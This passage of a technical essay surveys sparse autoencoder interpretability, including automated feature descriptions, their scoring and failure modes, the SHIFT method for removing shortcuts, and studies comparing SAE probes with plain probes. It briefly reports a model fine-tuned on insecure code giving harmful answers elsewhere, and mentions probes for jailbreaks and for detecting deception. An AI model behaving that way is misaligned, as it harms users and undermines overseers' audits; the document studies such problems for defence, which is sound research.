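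Developers usually have language models, rather than people, describe the features. This practice, called automated interpretation, began in 2023, when researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of a much smaller model, GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues adapted it to millions of SAE features.

Their program runs the model on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature activates. For each feature, it selects 40 passages of 32 tokens that contain an activation, marks the active tokens and records how strongly the feature activates on each. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then writes a short description of what the passages have in common. One feature activated on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

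A second step scores the description by testing whether a language model can use it to predict the feature's activations on other passages. Paulo and colleagues compared several scoring methods, including the four below. The costs are for scoring 100,000 features, mostly with Llama 70B.

| Method | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the feature activates on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 |
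| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | $676 |
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the feature | $588 |
| Embedding | Measure how close a passage is in meaning to the description | About $50 |

Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features. At these prices, a developer could describe all 34 million features in the largest dictionary for about $6,800 and score the descriptions by detection for about $200,000, far less than 280 years of salaries.

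Paulo and colleagues tested detection on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing would be right half the time. Median accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions. Scores also agreed fairly well with people's ratings of the descriptions, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

Some features are easier to describe by their effects. One feature had no simple description based on the text that activated it, but when the researchers increased its activation, the model produced words about reputation. For features like this, Paulo and colleagues proposed "intervention scoring", which tests whether a description fits the text the model writes after someone changes the feature.

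### Newer methods

The original program writes one description of a feature and stops. *SAEVerbalizer*, a 2026 paper on feature descriptions, cites newer systems in which an AI agent proposes a description, tests it against the feature's activations and revises it. The paper also presents its own method, which turns a feature's direction straight into text without looking at example passages. Kim and colleagues object that even in the systems with agents, a language model makes the final judgement, so its errors may go unnoticed.

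*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with two language models, one trained to describe an activation in ordinary text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that text. Auditors then don't need to review millions of entries. But each description covers the model's state at one point in one input, so the auditor must already have an input that activates the overfit feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) warns that these descriptions include verifiably false claims about the input, and that further training does not make such claims less frequent.

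### Why a narrow condition disappears from a description

A description can fit nearly all the passages and still leave out the condition that makes a feature overfit. Suppose a feature responds to female pronouns, but only when they refer to a nurse. All 40 passages will contain "she" or "her". The word "nurse" may come several sentences earlier, outside the 32 tokens the language model reads. Even if some passages include "nurse", "female pronouns" is a simpler description that fits all of them.

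The mistake will not show up in the score either. Suppose that 2% of random passages contain a female pronoun and that none of these pronouns refers to a nurse. A scoring model that relies on "female pronouns" will correctly classify all 100 activating passages and roughly 98 of the 100 random ones, for a score of about 99%. If the 100 non-activating passages were instead about women who are doctors or teachers, the scoring model would get all of them wrong and the score would fall to 50%, no better than guessing.

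Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Most features activate on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage is unlikely to contain the relevant word. The test then cannot distinguish a feature that responds to a word everywhere from one that responds to it only in a particular context. They suggest taking the non-activating passages from text that activates features with similar directions. In the nurse example, this would work if the dictionary also had an entry for female pronouns that refer to doctors. Otherwise, someone would have to think to check whether the feature depends on occupation.

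A rare additional trigger is just as easy to miss. If 1% of a feature's activations come from some unrelated phrase, there is a 67% chance that none of 40 randomly chosen activating passages will include it. A description that leaves out the phrase would be wrong about roughly one in 100 activating passages.

No single choice of passages works for every feature. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations led to a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activations showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a feature about food, passages from the whole range led to a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the description from the strongest activations.

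### One description for many features

A description may also fit many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed labels that Sam Marks and colleagues had written by hand for 722 SAE features in two language models. The 722 features had only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other.

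McCann also measured this in bits. Picking out one feature among 722 takes 9.5 bits, and the average label provides 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits leave about seven equally likely features. If one feature responds to all female pronouns and another only to those that refer to nurses, a reviewer who sees the same label on both will probably approve both.

Ordinary scoring misses this because it tests each description against one feature at a time. "Plural nouns" can score highly on all 101 features if it predicts when each of them activates. McCann proposes a test that compares a feature with its closest neighbours. The scoring model receives two passages, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour, and uses the description to pick the one that activates the feature. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann estimates that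 this test would take about 32 times as much work as a detection score, and did not run it with a language model.

These labels may overstate how often descriptions repeat in whole dictionaries, because many of the labelled features come from the same area of grammar. Some features that share a label are also in different layers and may just pass the same information along. McCann expects automatic descriptions to repeat at least as often, but has not tested this.

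The published labels had a separate field for notes, which were often more useful to an auditor than the labels themselves. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had notes with words such as "mostly" or "except", which indicates that the label was incomplete. A program that keeps only short labels would discard doubts such as "not sure if spurious", which was noted on a "plural nouns" feature.

### "Reasoning features" that respond to words

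A more ambitious label can be wrong altogether. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that a common method would label as "reasoning". The method selects the features whose activations differ most between worked-out reasoning and ordinary web text. But reasoning texts also contain more words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature for those words would also show a large difference.

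Ma and colleagues took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. These figures include small effects. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in most detail, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

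For 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words, the researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. It wrote ordinary text that activated the feature, and paraphrased the reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. Some features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". Gemini 3 Pro judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, because a feature that combined reasoning with a certain style of writing would fail. Ma and colleagues also accept that models may spread reasoning across many features.

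They offer a mathematical explanation for why an SAE might prefer the words. Suppose the dictionary's directions are at right angles and *hᵢ* is the activation along direction *i*. With the same kind of sparsity penalty *λ* as in the training formula for SAEs, the best strength for a dictionary entry has the size

max(|*hᵢ*| − *λ*/2, 0)

Every value therefore shrinks by *λ*/2, and anything smaller than that becomes zero. Suppose a reasoning text moves the activations by 1 along a direction for "wait" and by a total distance of about 1 across 100 other directions, or about 0.1 along each, in a pattern that varies from text to text. If *λ* is 0.4, the dictionary keeps 0.8 for "wait" but sets about 95% of the other values to zero. It retains little besides the word, even though the two parts were equally large in the model.

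A misleading label like this is a fault in the dictionary or its description, and does not mean that the model itself reasons by counting words. An auditor who found that a "reasoning" feature responds to "wait" would still need to test whether the model's answers depend on that feature.

### High scores from partly random dictionaries

High-scoring descriptions don't necessarily mean that a dictionary has found the model's real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionaries with random directions on language models including Gemma-2-2B. In one version, each direction started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of its starting point during training. The descriptions for this dictionary had an average detection accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained one.

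A direction can still learn a lot by moving 37 degrees, so the result is less damaging than it appears. Similarity between directions is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction that has moved 37 degrees from its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction favoured by training. In a more severe test, Korznikov and colleagues kept the weights that determine when each entry activates at their random values, and only about 30% of the entries had description scores above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues found a median score of only 0.54 for an untrained SAE. Description scores can therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from an untrained one, but they may not distinguish a good dictionary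 from a mediocre one.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most common features and missed nearly all of the rare ones.

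This was a hard test, with 32 features per dimension, and real models may have fewer. The features also occurred independently of each other, unlike those in real text. But if SAEs on real models favour common features in the same way, a feature that applies only to a narrow set of inputs may be missing from the dictionary, in which case no reviewer could reject it.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

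Retraining an SAE can also change which features a reviewer sees. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They counted a dictionary entry as shared if the other dictionary had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries. Among nine dictionaries of about 32,000 entries each, trained on a smaller model, an average of 35% of a dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the others.

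Some of the entries without counterparts were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The closest match in the second dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, so a reviewer who had only that dictionary would have missed the legal citation feature.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the entries that change. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on GPT-2 and found that an average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the model and dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser. Most entries reappeared almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did.

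The unstable entries tended to be rare and to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries. Removing them affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable entries did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their rarity. This is somewhat reassuring, but like a held-out test, this average could hide an entry that matters only on a few unusual inputs. Together, the unstable entries covered much the same region of the activation space in every dictionary, but each SAE divided that region differently, so an auditor may find a narrow feature in one dictionary and only fragments of it in another.

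The SAE's settings also complicate tests of whether a feature depends on wording. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active in SAEs that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input. In GPT-2, common features almost always survived the paraphrase. For rarer features, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the average chance of surviving fell from 65% to 50% as *k* rose from 32 to 128.

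Many of the rarer features had scores only just high enough to remain in the top *k*, so a small change in the activations could remove them. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. An auditor might conclude that a feature that disappears under paraphrase is overfit to particular words, but the disappearance may result from how the SAE selects entries, even if the model still represents the same property.

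### Directing human attention

In Kim and colleagues' system, DECODE, people judge a small number of carefully chosen features, and a program extends their judgements to the rest. The aim is to find out which feature descriptions are reliable before anyone uses them in later work such as a safety audit.

Three language models each describe every feature, and three methods score each description. The reviewer sees where the descriptions agree, along with 20 passages that activate the feature, and works through three stages:

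1. The reviewer compares pairs of features with similar directions and looks for arbitrary splits of a single concept.
2. For the remaining features, the reviewer decides whether the descriptions match the passages.
3. If they do not match, the reviewer decides whether the descriptions missed a pattern in the form of the text, missed a pattern in its context, or could not have succeeded because the feature has no coherent pattern.

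At each stage, the program first selects typical cases from different groups. As the reviewer labels them, the program trains a classifier on the labels and then selects cases that are hard for it to classify. Near the end, the program shows cases where the main classifier is confident but two others disagree with it. The main classifier then labels all the cases the reviewer has not seen.

Comparing features in pairs can expose problems that are missed when each is described separately. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded only to "state". Both descriptions were accurate, but an expert who saw the features side by side realized that the first covered the prefix with one arbitrary exception, "state".

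Kim and colleagues tested DECODE with three interpretability researchers on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B. Each researcher assigned 138 to 168 labels in about two hours, and the program used these to label the entire dictionary. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy against reference labels that one of the paper's authors and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, prepared for the 233 features that at least one researcher had placed in a final category by hand. They used macro-F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms for each of the five final categories and gives every category equal weight.

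| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One researcher, with the classifier's labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two researchers combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three researchers combined | 0.62 |
| One researcher's manual labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The classifier's labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

People found 67% to 87% of the features without a coherent pattern, while automatic scores alone found 10% and classified most of the rest as well explained. It was difficult to extend people's judgements to features they had not labelled. The classifier's own labels were poor, although the reference set was unusually hard for it because the program had deliberately selected many ambiguous features. The three researchers did better together largely because, between them, they had labelled every feature in the reference set by hand. Their score of 0.62 therefore measures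 human judgement on 233 features and gives little information about the other 16,151.

DECODE also classifies features by how well they are explained, not by whether they are overfit. A feature counts as well explained if its description matches its activations, so "an invoice, but not on a Monday" could pass easily. An auditor could replace the categories with "sound" and "overfit", but the classifier needs examples of both. If 100 features in a million are overfit, a random sample of 168 has less than a 2% chance of including one. Choosing typical features first would probably not help, since a narrow overfit feature is unlikely to be typical of its group.

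Reviewing pairs of features also does little to reveal faulty combinations. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, so DECODE by default shows only pairs whose directions have a cosine of at least 0.40. This is a sensible way to find two features that split one concept. But "invoice" and "Monday" are unrelated and would probably have very different directions, so the reviewer would never see them together.

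## Does it help to inspect only the features a decision depends on?

An auditor worried about one kind of decision does not need to review a whole dictionary of features. Most features don't influence whether a filter flags an invoice, and the ones that do might form a list short enough for a person to read carefully. SHIFT, which Sam Marks proposed for telling apart classifiers that give identical answers, works this way. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on a planted shortcut, a perfect correlation between gender and profession.

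### How SHIFT works

SHIFT needs a classifier built on a language model, the data it was trained on, and SAEs for the model's layers. It has four steps:

1. A program estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and lists the features above some threshold.
2. A person looks at texts that activate each listed feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task.
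3. The program ablates the features that the person judged irrelevant.
4. If necessary, the developer retrains the classifier's last layer on the same data, with those features still switched off.

For the first step, let *m* be the classifier's loss on an input *x*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If a feature has activation *a* on that input, the effect of ablating it is

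*m*(*x* with *a* set to 0) − *m*(*x*) ≈ −*a* · ∂*m*/∂*a*

The left side is exact, but it requires a separate run of the model for every feature. The right side is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate as the activation falls to zero. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.3, the slope is −0.3 and the estimated effect is 0.6. One run of the model and one backward pass give the activations and slopes for all features. The program adds up each feature's effects over each text and then averages the totals over the training set.

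Marks and colleagues found that the first-order estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers. They therefore used a slower version, which replaces the slope at *a* with the average slope at ten points between zero and *a*.

### Professors and nurses

The data were short professional biographies, labelled by profession and gender. The researchers built an ambiguous training set that contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by using either property. They also built a balanced set for evaluation, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

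The classifier mostly learned to detect gender. On the balanced set, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the profession only 62% of the time. A classifier that used gender alone would score 100% and 50%. In the worst of the four groups, it got the profession right only 24% of the time.

The first step of SHIFT produced a list of 67 features. The researchers looked up each one on a website showing the texts that activate it most, and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, mostly because they concerned gender. When they repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, they rejected 43 of 46 features. The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced set. Accuracy for gender should be close to 50%, which is chance.

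| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Neurons for gender ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

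After retraining, both classifiers did as well as ones trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Retraining on the ambiguous set was safe because the ablation had removed most of the information about gender, so the classifier had to learn profession. In Gemma-2-2B, the ablation also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions, and retraining repaired this.

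Neurons were a poor substitute for SAE features. Almost none had a clear meaning, so the researchers gave up on judging them by hand. Even when they used the balanced labels to pick the neurons most responsible for gender, ablating them worked much less well, because those neurons also helped to recognise professions. Another method that needs no balanced data, which classifies a text by its similarity to a set of concepts, reached 83% on Pythia and 90% on Gemma.

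The researchers had 16 SAEs for Pythia-70M with about 33,000 features each, or roughly 524,000 in total. At one minute per feature, a person would need more than four years to review them all, but only about an hour to review the 67 on the list. False alarms also matter much less, because 82% of the listed features were irrelevant. Even a reviewer who failed to reject 5% of the irrelevant features and wrongly rejected 10% of the relevant ones would be right about nearly 98% of the rejections.

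However, the researchers who judged the features had planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew that gender was the problem. They had the same kind of advantage as the participants in earlier experiments who did better after a warning. The result is good evidence that a person can remove a known shortcut this way, but weaker evidence that a person would discover an unknown one.

### A task that single words can solve

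The most damaging criticism of the experiment is that the task was too easy. Words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" reveal a person's gender in a biography, so an SAE needs only features for individual words to do well.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* by ablating features in different parts of Pythia-70M. Ablating gender features only in the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers before the model combines any words, raised accuracy for profession from 59% to 86%. Ablating them throughout the model raised it to 88%. In a similar test by other researchers, ablating only the 10 embedding features on the original list gave 85.6%, slightly more than ablating the other 45.

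These other researchers then tried a method that doesn't use SAEs. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous biographies and trained a new probe on the remaining text. It reached 93.7% on the balanced set, matching SHIFT with retraining, although it used an earlier layer than the original experiment. At the original layer, the same method reached 86.5%. They concluded that biographies are a poor test of SHIFT, but did not claim that SHIFT is a bad method. A better test would involve a property that no list of words can capture, such as whether a model is deceiving the user.

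Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated shortcuts. But Marks still thought the main argument for SHIFT held. Most other ways of removing a shortcut need labelled examples that separate it from the intended property, and SHIFT does not. Deleting words doesn't need such examples either, but it works only if the shortcut consists of words that somebody can list.

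### When a person cannot judge the feature

Marks also objected to the second step. If a classifier had learned what clever people believe instead of what is true, the program could probably still list the features behind the classifier's answers. But a person would see almost the same texts for a feature that means "true according to clever people" as for one that means "true". Marks expected SHIFT to fail completely here, because telling the two features apart would be as hard as telling the two classifiers apart.

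The difficulty is that people interpret a feature from its inputs and outputs, meaning the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. SHIFT was supposed to help when a classifier's inputs and outputs are not enough to judge it, but a feature's inputs and outputs may not be enough to judge the feature either.

One of two ways forward that Marks suggested is to interpret a feature by its role among other features, including what activates it and what it affects. A commenter gave an example. Suppose a model has a feature for how clever the person asking a question is. If the feature affects only how the model phrases its answer, it is probably harmless, but if it affects which answer the model gives, that is a warning sign. The same texts would activate the feature in both cases. Marks and colleagues had already used a program to map the features behind thousands of small behaviours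 in Pythia-70M, and Marks hoped that such a catalogue would help with this kind of interpretation. However, Marks called the catalogue rather slapdash and had no good way to measure its quality.

The other suggestion is to use SHIFT where an unwanted feature would look out of place. In the vault example, a reviewer could recognise a camera feature as suspicious without subtle judgement. A weekday feature in a fraud filter would also stand out.

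A second commenter asked whether SHIFT works without examples that separate the two properties. The researchers interpreted features using a large collection of ordinary text, which must contain some male nurses and female professors. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies would probably have been enough, since a person would still notice that a feature activates on female pronouns. Those biographies would not rule out a feature that activates on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, because every woman in that set is a nurse. Marks considered this hypothesis a bit crazy for the biographies, but expected such possibilities to be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour. An auditor looking for overfit combinations is mainly concerned with features of this kind.

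### What a ranking of single features can miss

The first step measures each feature's effect separately, so it can miss features that are redundant with each other. Suppose the email filter has two cues for fraud, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1, and its score is *a* + *b*, capped at 1. Ablating either cue alone leaves the score at 1, so each appears to have no effect, although ablating both would reduce the score to zero. The first-order estimate is also zero, because a small decrease in either cue doesn't change the score.

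The slower version of the estimate partly solves this problem. If the program shrinks both cues together, the score starts to fall once they drop below one half, and each cue gets about half of the credit. The program can do this for features in the same layer, but if one cue is in a later layer and depends on the other, it has to shrink them separately, and both could still be missing from the list.

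Networks seem to spread their evidence over many features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that suppressed eight chosen SAE features, one at a time, in a network that recognises aircraft. On average, suppressing a feature wherever it was active in an image lowered the score of the correct class by only 0.098, and suppressing it only where it was most active lowered the score by 0.007. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, so the chosen features did matter, but none was decisive on its own. The experiment did not measure the effect of suppressing several features at once, so it does not show how large their joint effect would be.

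Rules that combine features cause a different difficulty. If the email filter flags invoices that do not arrive on a Monday, "invoice" and "Monday" may both appear on the list, since the answer depends on both. A reviewer would probably reject "Monday", which would fix the fault. But in Hubinger's example, where a network labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, the reviewer would have good reason to keep both features, because the network needs them to recognise dogs and cats. SHIFT can only switch a feature off everywhere, so it cannot remove just the rule that combines the two.

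On the other hand, a short list makes it practical to inspect features in pairs. The 67 features in the Pythia experiment form 2,211 pairs, which a person could review in about 37 hours at one minute each. The full set of 524,000 features forms more than 100 billion pairs.

SHIFT may also miss features that matter only rarely. Because the program averages effects over the training set, a feature that changes the loss by 2 on one email in 10,000 has an average effect of 0.0002, which would almost certainly fall below the threshold. So SHIFT is better suited to finding shortcuts, which affect many examples, than memorised examples or rare combinations. A developer could instead run the first step on a few unusual inputs, but would have to know which ones to choose.

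The list also depends on the SAEs. Marks and colleagues note that a person cannot interpret any part of the model that the SAEs fail to capture. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, most SAEs missed the rarer features. Using a different SAE may lead to a different edit. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs from different random seeds on image networks and paired up features with similar directions. Removing a feature and removing its partner had nearly the same effect on the network's output in only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the network and dictionary size.

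### Turning the experiment into a benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of how well an SAE separates concepts. If *A*₀ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the intended property, *A*₁ its accuracy after the ablation, and *A*₂ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on that property, the score is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (*A*₂ − *A*₀)

A score of 1 means the ablation recovered all of the lost accuracy, and 0 means it recovered none. The original result for Pythia-70M, before retraining, would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

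Instead of a person, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) rated how closely each feature was related to each concept, based on five texts that activated the feature and five words that the feature made more likely. It tended to miss real connections. After the researchers adjusted its instructions using 60 features they had labelled themselves, its agreement with them was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

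They also tried a faster version without a judge. It trains a probe on the unwanted property, such as gender, and ablates the features that contribute most to the probe. This became the usual version of the benchmark, known as spurious correlation removal. It measures whether an SAE represents a concept with only a few features. Because the developer has to name the concept and supply labels for it, the benchmark does not test whether anyone could discover a shortcut by reading features.

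On the original task, a single newer SAE in one layer of Pythia-70M raised accuracy for profession to 90%, slightly higher than the 16 older SAEs achieved together. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the strength of the shortcut depended on details of training, such as how many examples the probe processed at a time. Their probes on Gemma-2-2B mostly learned profession, while the probe in the original experiment had mostly learned gender.

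*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) then applied the test to more than 200 SAEs, as part of a larger set of benchmarks. Most designs scored worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries. A likely reason is that larger dictionaries split a concept into more pieces. Zero ablation removes a concept completely only if it covers every feature that represents it, so a few remaining pieces can preserve the shortcut. Allowing more ablations did not remove the pattern. One design, Matryoshka, generally improved with size, probably because it learns broad and narrow features at the same time. Splitting gives a reviewer who uses SHIFT a longer list to inspect and more chances to overlook a piece.

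A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), casts doubt on these scores. Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them to measure how well each SAE recovered the real features. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the known features. With the standard setting of ten ablated features, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The scores still had a rank correlation of 0.65 with one measure of true quality, but this fell to −0.64 with 500 ablated features, meaning that better SAEs tended to score worse.

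Chanin also found problems on a real language model. In two of four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the score at the standard setting fell as training went on. Chanin advises researchers not to use the benchmark, although others still used it in November 2026, including in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). Because of these failures, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that an SAE would be useful for SHIFT. They do not undermine the original experiment, which measured accuracy on balanced biographies directly.

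### SAEs against plain probes

If SAE features correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them should have less opportunity to learn coincidences. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests this idea on 113 datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, the researchers trained a probe on only the SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared this probe with ordinary methods that used all the activations, such as a linear probe.

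They also tested whether a developer would benefit from adding SAE probes to the other available methods. For each dataset, the developer would choose the method that did best on validation data and apply it to the test data. With plenty of clean data, the developer would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having SAE probes available slightly lowered the average result. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

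The most relevant test for overfitting used eight datasets in which the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. SAE probes often did worse than plain probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English text and then in French translations. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best SAE feature scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. A reviewer who saw the description "mentions of living rooms" would have approved the feature.

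The researchers also tried something close to SHIFT. They took the eight most useful features for a task, had a language model rank them by relevance, and removed those at the bottom. Keeping only the top feature raised the score on the changed test data by 0.024 for the living room task and 0.052 for a task on logical entailment. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the change in the data. Most of that drop came from features that looked relevant but did not generalise, so removing irrelevant features could not have fixed it.

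An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE probes when they could use each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text. This change raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the study had compared them with a weak alternative, and the share fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also make good use of the whole text. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong method to compare them with.

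Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached similar conclusions in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, then tested them on new sources of requests and new "jailbreaks" (phrasings meant to get around a model's safety training). A plain linear probe was almost perfect even on the new data. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes that combined several SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Partly because of these results, the team gave less priority to basic research on SAEs.

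### Discovering a shortcut or removing it

The same project produced one of the better examples of an analyst finding a shortcut that nobody had planted. When Smith and colleagues looked at the SAE features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, one appeared to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that some harmless requests were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, so the plain probes also benefited from what the SAE had revealed. They doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

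This discovery came from a short list of features that separated two classes, much like the first step of SHIFT. It supports inspecting only the features a decision depends on, at least when the shortcut is a single, easily recognised feature. It does not show that SAEs are necessary, because an ordinary probe could also expose the full-stop shortcut in the ChatGPT data. Smith and colleagues suspected that a probe might have worked on their own data too.

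Marks argued that most of these comparisons did not test SHIFT. Even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier can learn a coincidence from a small set of meaningful features as easily as from raw activations. Marks thought a fairer test would have a person approve or reject features based on their understanding of them, as in the biographies experiment. The experiment with relevance rankings came closest to this, and its gains were small.

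Marks was also unsure whether interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations, and was more impressed that SHIFT could remove a known one without gender labels. Marks estimated that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, and that most of the rest comes from situations where developers know what might be wrong but cannot collect data that isolates it. One commenter doubted that such situations would be common if developers put the effort they would spend on interpretability into collecting data instead. The commenter is probably right about ordinary shortcuts, since finding a few male nurses is easier than training 16 SAEs, but collecting true statements that no expert believes is much harder.

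### A result on a larger model

The SHIFT experiments used models with at most about 2 billion parameters. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in a 32-billion-parameter model, without SAEs or a human judge. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this as a shortcut, in which the model learns the task along with the malicious-programmer style that all the training examples share.

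Their method fine-tunes the model twice. After the first round, it finds the pair of directions, *u* for output and *v* for input, that accounts for the largest part of the change in each set of weights. It then discards the result and starts again from the original model. In the second round, it replaces each update *g* with

*g* − ⟨*g*, *uvᵀ*⟩ *uvᵀ*

where ⟨*g*, *uvᵀ*⟩ measures how far the update goes in the direction found earlier. The subtraction stops the model from moving further in that direction. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this removed all the harmful answers that the researchers measured and kept 98% of the improvement on the coding task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced harmful answers about fivefold.

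Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that developers should not ablate an unwanted feature, because the model may have legitimate uses for it. For example, SHIFT's ablations damaged Gemma-2-2B before it was retrained. Their own method preserves what the model had already learned and only prevents new reliance on the feature. However, it assumes that the shortcut is the same in every example and affects the weights more strongly than the task does. A rule that applies only to a rare combination of features would contribute little to the overall change in the weights, so the directions the method finds would probably describe something else.

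## Can tools find combinations of features instead of single ones?

SHIFT gives a reviewer a list of single features to accept or reject. An activation atlas instead shows which combinations of neurons are common in a network. People have used one to discover faults that nobody had planted in an image classifier.

### Reading combinations off a map

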